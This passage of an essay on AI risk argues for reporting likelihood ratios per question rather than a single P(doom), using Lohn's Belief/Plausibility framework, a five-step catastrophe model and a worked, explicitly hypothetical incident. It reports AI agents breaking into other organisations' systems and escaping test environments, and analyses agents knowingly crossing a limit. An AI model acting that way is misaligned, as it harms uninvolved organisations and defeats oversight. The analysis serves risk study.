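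The essay overstates its case when it says that a thousand years of safe AI would not change anyone's prior. A model with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year gives a thousand safe years a probability of about 0.004%, and a model with a 0.01% chance gives them about 90%, so the likelihood ratio is over 20,000 in favor of the second. The argument does hold for a model in which the danger starts only when AI passes a level of ability it hasn't reached, because until then that model makes the same predictions as an optimistic one. Many pessimists hold a view like this, but they usually expect warning signs on the way, and the essay doesn't show that optimists expect the same ones.

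Its stronger argument is that one event can move people with different frameworks in opposite directions. Suppose a new model finds a large number of unknown security holes in widely used software. One person concludes that AI's abilities are outrunning anyone's control over it, while another expects the scare to make governments regulate in time. More evidence can therefore push the two further apart.

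In 2026, Robins lowered his probability that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%, partly because AI agents had broken into other organisations' databases. Companies and officials had responded quickly to the same run of incidents, so he also raised his probability that people would stop a rogue AI in time from 20% to 30%. If the claims on the Doom Train simply multiplied, the first change would raise his P(doom) by about 21% and the second would lower it by about 12%, for a net rise of 6%. The incidents changed his mind about two important questions but had little effect on the P(doom) in his title.

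Reporting only the effect on catastrophe loses nearly all of that information. Reporting a likelihood ratio for each question keeps it, just as separate ratios for each theory of consciousness showed what the Digital Consciousness Model's average had hidden.

One common definition of "doom" is the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite stretch of history can show that a loss is permanent, since people might always recover later. The essay offers a proof that any test that always gives an answer will misclassify some futures. It also conjectures that the best tests of a given length under two different frameworks would sort some futures differently. A more ordinary problem is that "doom" need not mean extinction. Under Robins's first post, Peter Wildeford, who had taken part in the forecasters' study, put his P(doom) at 20% to 30% but literal extinction below 5%. Most of his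 P(doom) came from futures in which people survive but lose control.

To get around these problems, the essay recommends finding precursors, events that rival frameworks agree must come before a catastrophe. Its example is an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million of computing power on its own. The two sides must also agree beforehand in which direction each result should shift their views. This means agreeing on likelihoods, which rival laboratories could try to do before running a test.

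### Belief, plausibility and the unseen sides of a die

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) instead suggests keeping P(doom) and asking two more questions, how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

He explains why with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. One side out of six certainly has a star, so your *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides certainly don't, so the *Plausibility* of rolling a star is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the *probability* is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from not knowing what is on the hidden sides, and seeing them would close it.

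Belief and Plausibility come from a theory of evidence that statisticians developed as an alternative to ordinary probability. For the die, they are the lowest and highest probabilities of rolling a star over every possible prior on the hidden sides. If each hidden side has a star with probability q, the chance of rolling a star is (1 + 3q)/6, which runs from 1/6 when q is 0 to 4/6 when q is 1. Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail when an analyst combines the judgments of experts who contradict each other.

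Lohn represents an expert's view on AI catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. He applies this to a study in which a worried group of experts put that probability at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%.

| Group | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of none | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
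|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 0.9985 |
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.5005 |

The two probabilities differ by a factor of 250, yet the groups could have equal Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the case *against* it. Lohn doesn't claim that they do. Nobody asked them, and he thinks their stated reasons point to different Beliefs. But his example shows that a single probability leaves out information about the evidence behind it. An estimate of 25% based on almost no evidence should change much more with the next piece of news than one based on a great deal. Similarly, the two glass examiners would both report 385, though one had measured 300 windows and the other 100,000.

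Lohn combines the views of two experts, one 15% and the other 20% confident of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, the standard rules give a combined Belief of 0.32. If the rest is certainty that nothing will happen, one rule gives 0.042 and another gives 0.03. The combined figure can therefore be higher than either expert's or far lower, depending on what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%.

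Bayes' theorem also gives 0.042, as Lohn remarks, but only if both experts started from even odds. The calculation multiplies their odds of 0.176 and 0.25 as if those were likelihood ratios, which is the mistake Jane and James would make by multiplying their posteriors. Suppose both experts had started at 10% (odds of 1 to 9). Their likelihood ratios are then 1.6 and 2.25, so both have seen evidence that *favours* catastrophe. If that evidence is independent, the combined probability is 28%.

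Lohn's questions are worth asking, but they don't replace a likelihood ratio. The answer to "How strong is the evidence for this?" is a number from 0 to 1, and a listener with a different prior can't calculate a posterior from it. Lohn admits that the combination rules can give strange results and that experts may answer his questions no more accurately than they estimate probabilities. He recommends the questions mainly as a way to think and talk more clearly about risk. Someone reporting a likelihood ratio can get the same benefit by adding a sentence about how much data each likelihood is based on.

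### Evidence about one step

The reviewer's 2.6% shows why evidence about AI usually says little about catastrophe directly. He multiplied five probabilities.

| What has to go wrong | His probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training does not align them | 30% |
| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% |
| Nobody shuts the agents down after a near miss | 40% |
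| The agents are able to defeat humanity | 80% |

Suppose an experiment proves that ordinary training doesn't align such agents. The second probability becomes 100% and the product rises to 8.6%. The odds of catastrophe rise by a factor of only 3.6, even though the evidence for the second step is conclusive. An experiment with an LR of 5 for that step would multiply the odds of catastrophe by about 2.3.

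Even those figures assume that the probabilities of the other four steps don't change. The MIRI researcher replies that the reviewer has committed what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people list many steps, give each a middling probability and forget to update the later ones after an earlier one goes wrong. The researcher's side would say that if ordinary training fails, better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the third step from 30% to 60% would bring the total to 17% and the LR for catastrophe to about 8. The researcher adds that the five steps leave out other routes to disaster, such as people misusing an AI that does what it is told.

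The same experiment therefore has an LR for catastrophe of 3.6 or 8, depending on assumptions about later steps that the experimenter has no special knowledge of. Forensic scientists face the same problem and leave the question of guilt to the court. AI researchers can likewise report on the step their evidence concerns and let readers combine the result with their own assumptions about the other steps.

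### A model report on one incident

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly escaped the closed environments where developers were testing them and did damage elsewhere. In a hypothetical incident of this kind, a group of agents enters the computer systems of an uninvolved company during a security test. Investigators have the logs, including the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. All the probabilities below are also invented.

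Everyone agrees that the entry took place, so the useful question is why. Three explanations are worth comparing:

- The agents understood that the systems were off limits and went in anyway.
- The agents mistook the systems for part of the test.
- A person directed them there.

Each probability in the table is conditional on the findings above it, so readers can multiply the probabilities within each column without assuming that the findings are independent.

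| Finding | Knew the limit | Misread the limit | Directed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logs mention the limit before the entry | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| The agents did not hide what they did | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The logs contain no instruction to go in | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| All three findings | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.004 |

The evidence favours the first explanation over the second by a likelihood ratio of 2.2, and over the third by a ratio of 50. Leaving out the second finding, which favours the innocent explanation, would have raised the first ratio from 2.2 to 5.

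The 0.1 is the least well supported number. An agent that has misread a limit may still mention it, for example to explain why it thinks the limit doesn't apply, and nobody knows how often that happens. If reasonable estimates range from 0.02 to 0.3, the ratio between the first two explanations ranges from 11 down to 0.7. The table gives the break-even prior for each ratio, assuming those are the only two explanations.

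| Ratio, "knew" against "misread" | Prior needed to reach 50% | Prior needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 57% | 92% |
| 2.2 | 31% | 80% |
| 11 | 8% | 45% |

The report might read:

> During a security test, AI agents entered the systems of a company that was not part of the test. I compared three explanations, which were that the agents knew the systems were off limits, that they mistook them for part of the test, and that a person directed them there. The agents mentioned the limit in the logs before they entered, they did not hide what they did, and I found no instruction to go in. These findings are about 50 times as probable if the agents knew the limit as if a person directed them. They are about twice as probable if the agents knew the limit as if they misread it, but that ratio could be between 0.7 and 11, because I have little basis for estimating how often an agent that misreads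 a limit would mention it. Considering only these last two explanations, readers who thought a knowing breach at least 58% likely before seeing this evidence should still favour it, and those who put it below 8% should still favour a misreading. For readers in between, the answer depends on how often an agent that misreads a limit would mention it. I examined this incident because the developer disclosed it, and I have not seen the logs of undisclosed incidents. My ratios concern the cause of this incident and do not measure the risk of a catastrophe.

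Because the range includes 1, readers can't tell which of the first two explanations the evidence favours. Many would find that disappointing after an alarming incident, but it shows the developer what to measure. Engineers can write test instructions that are easy to misread, run agents on them and count how many of the agents that go past the limit mention it first. If 12 out of 100 such agents did, the plausible range for the 0.1 estimate would shrink to roughly 0.06 to 0.20, and the ratio would lie between about 1.1 and 3.5. The evidence would then favour a knowing breach across the whole range, though only weakly.
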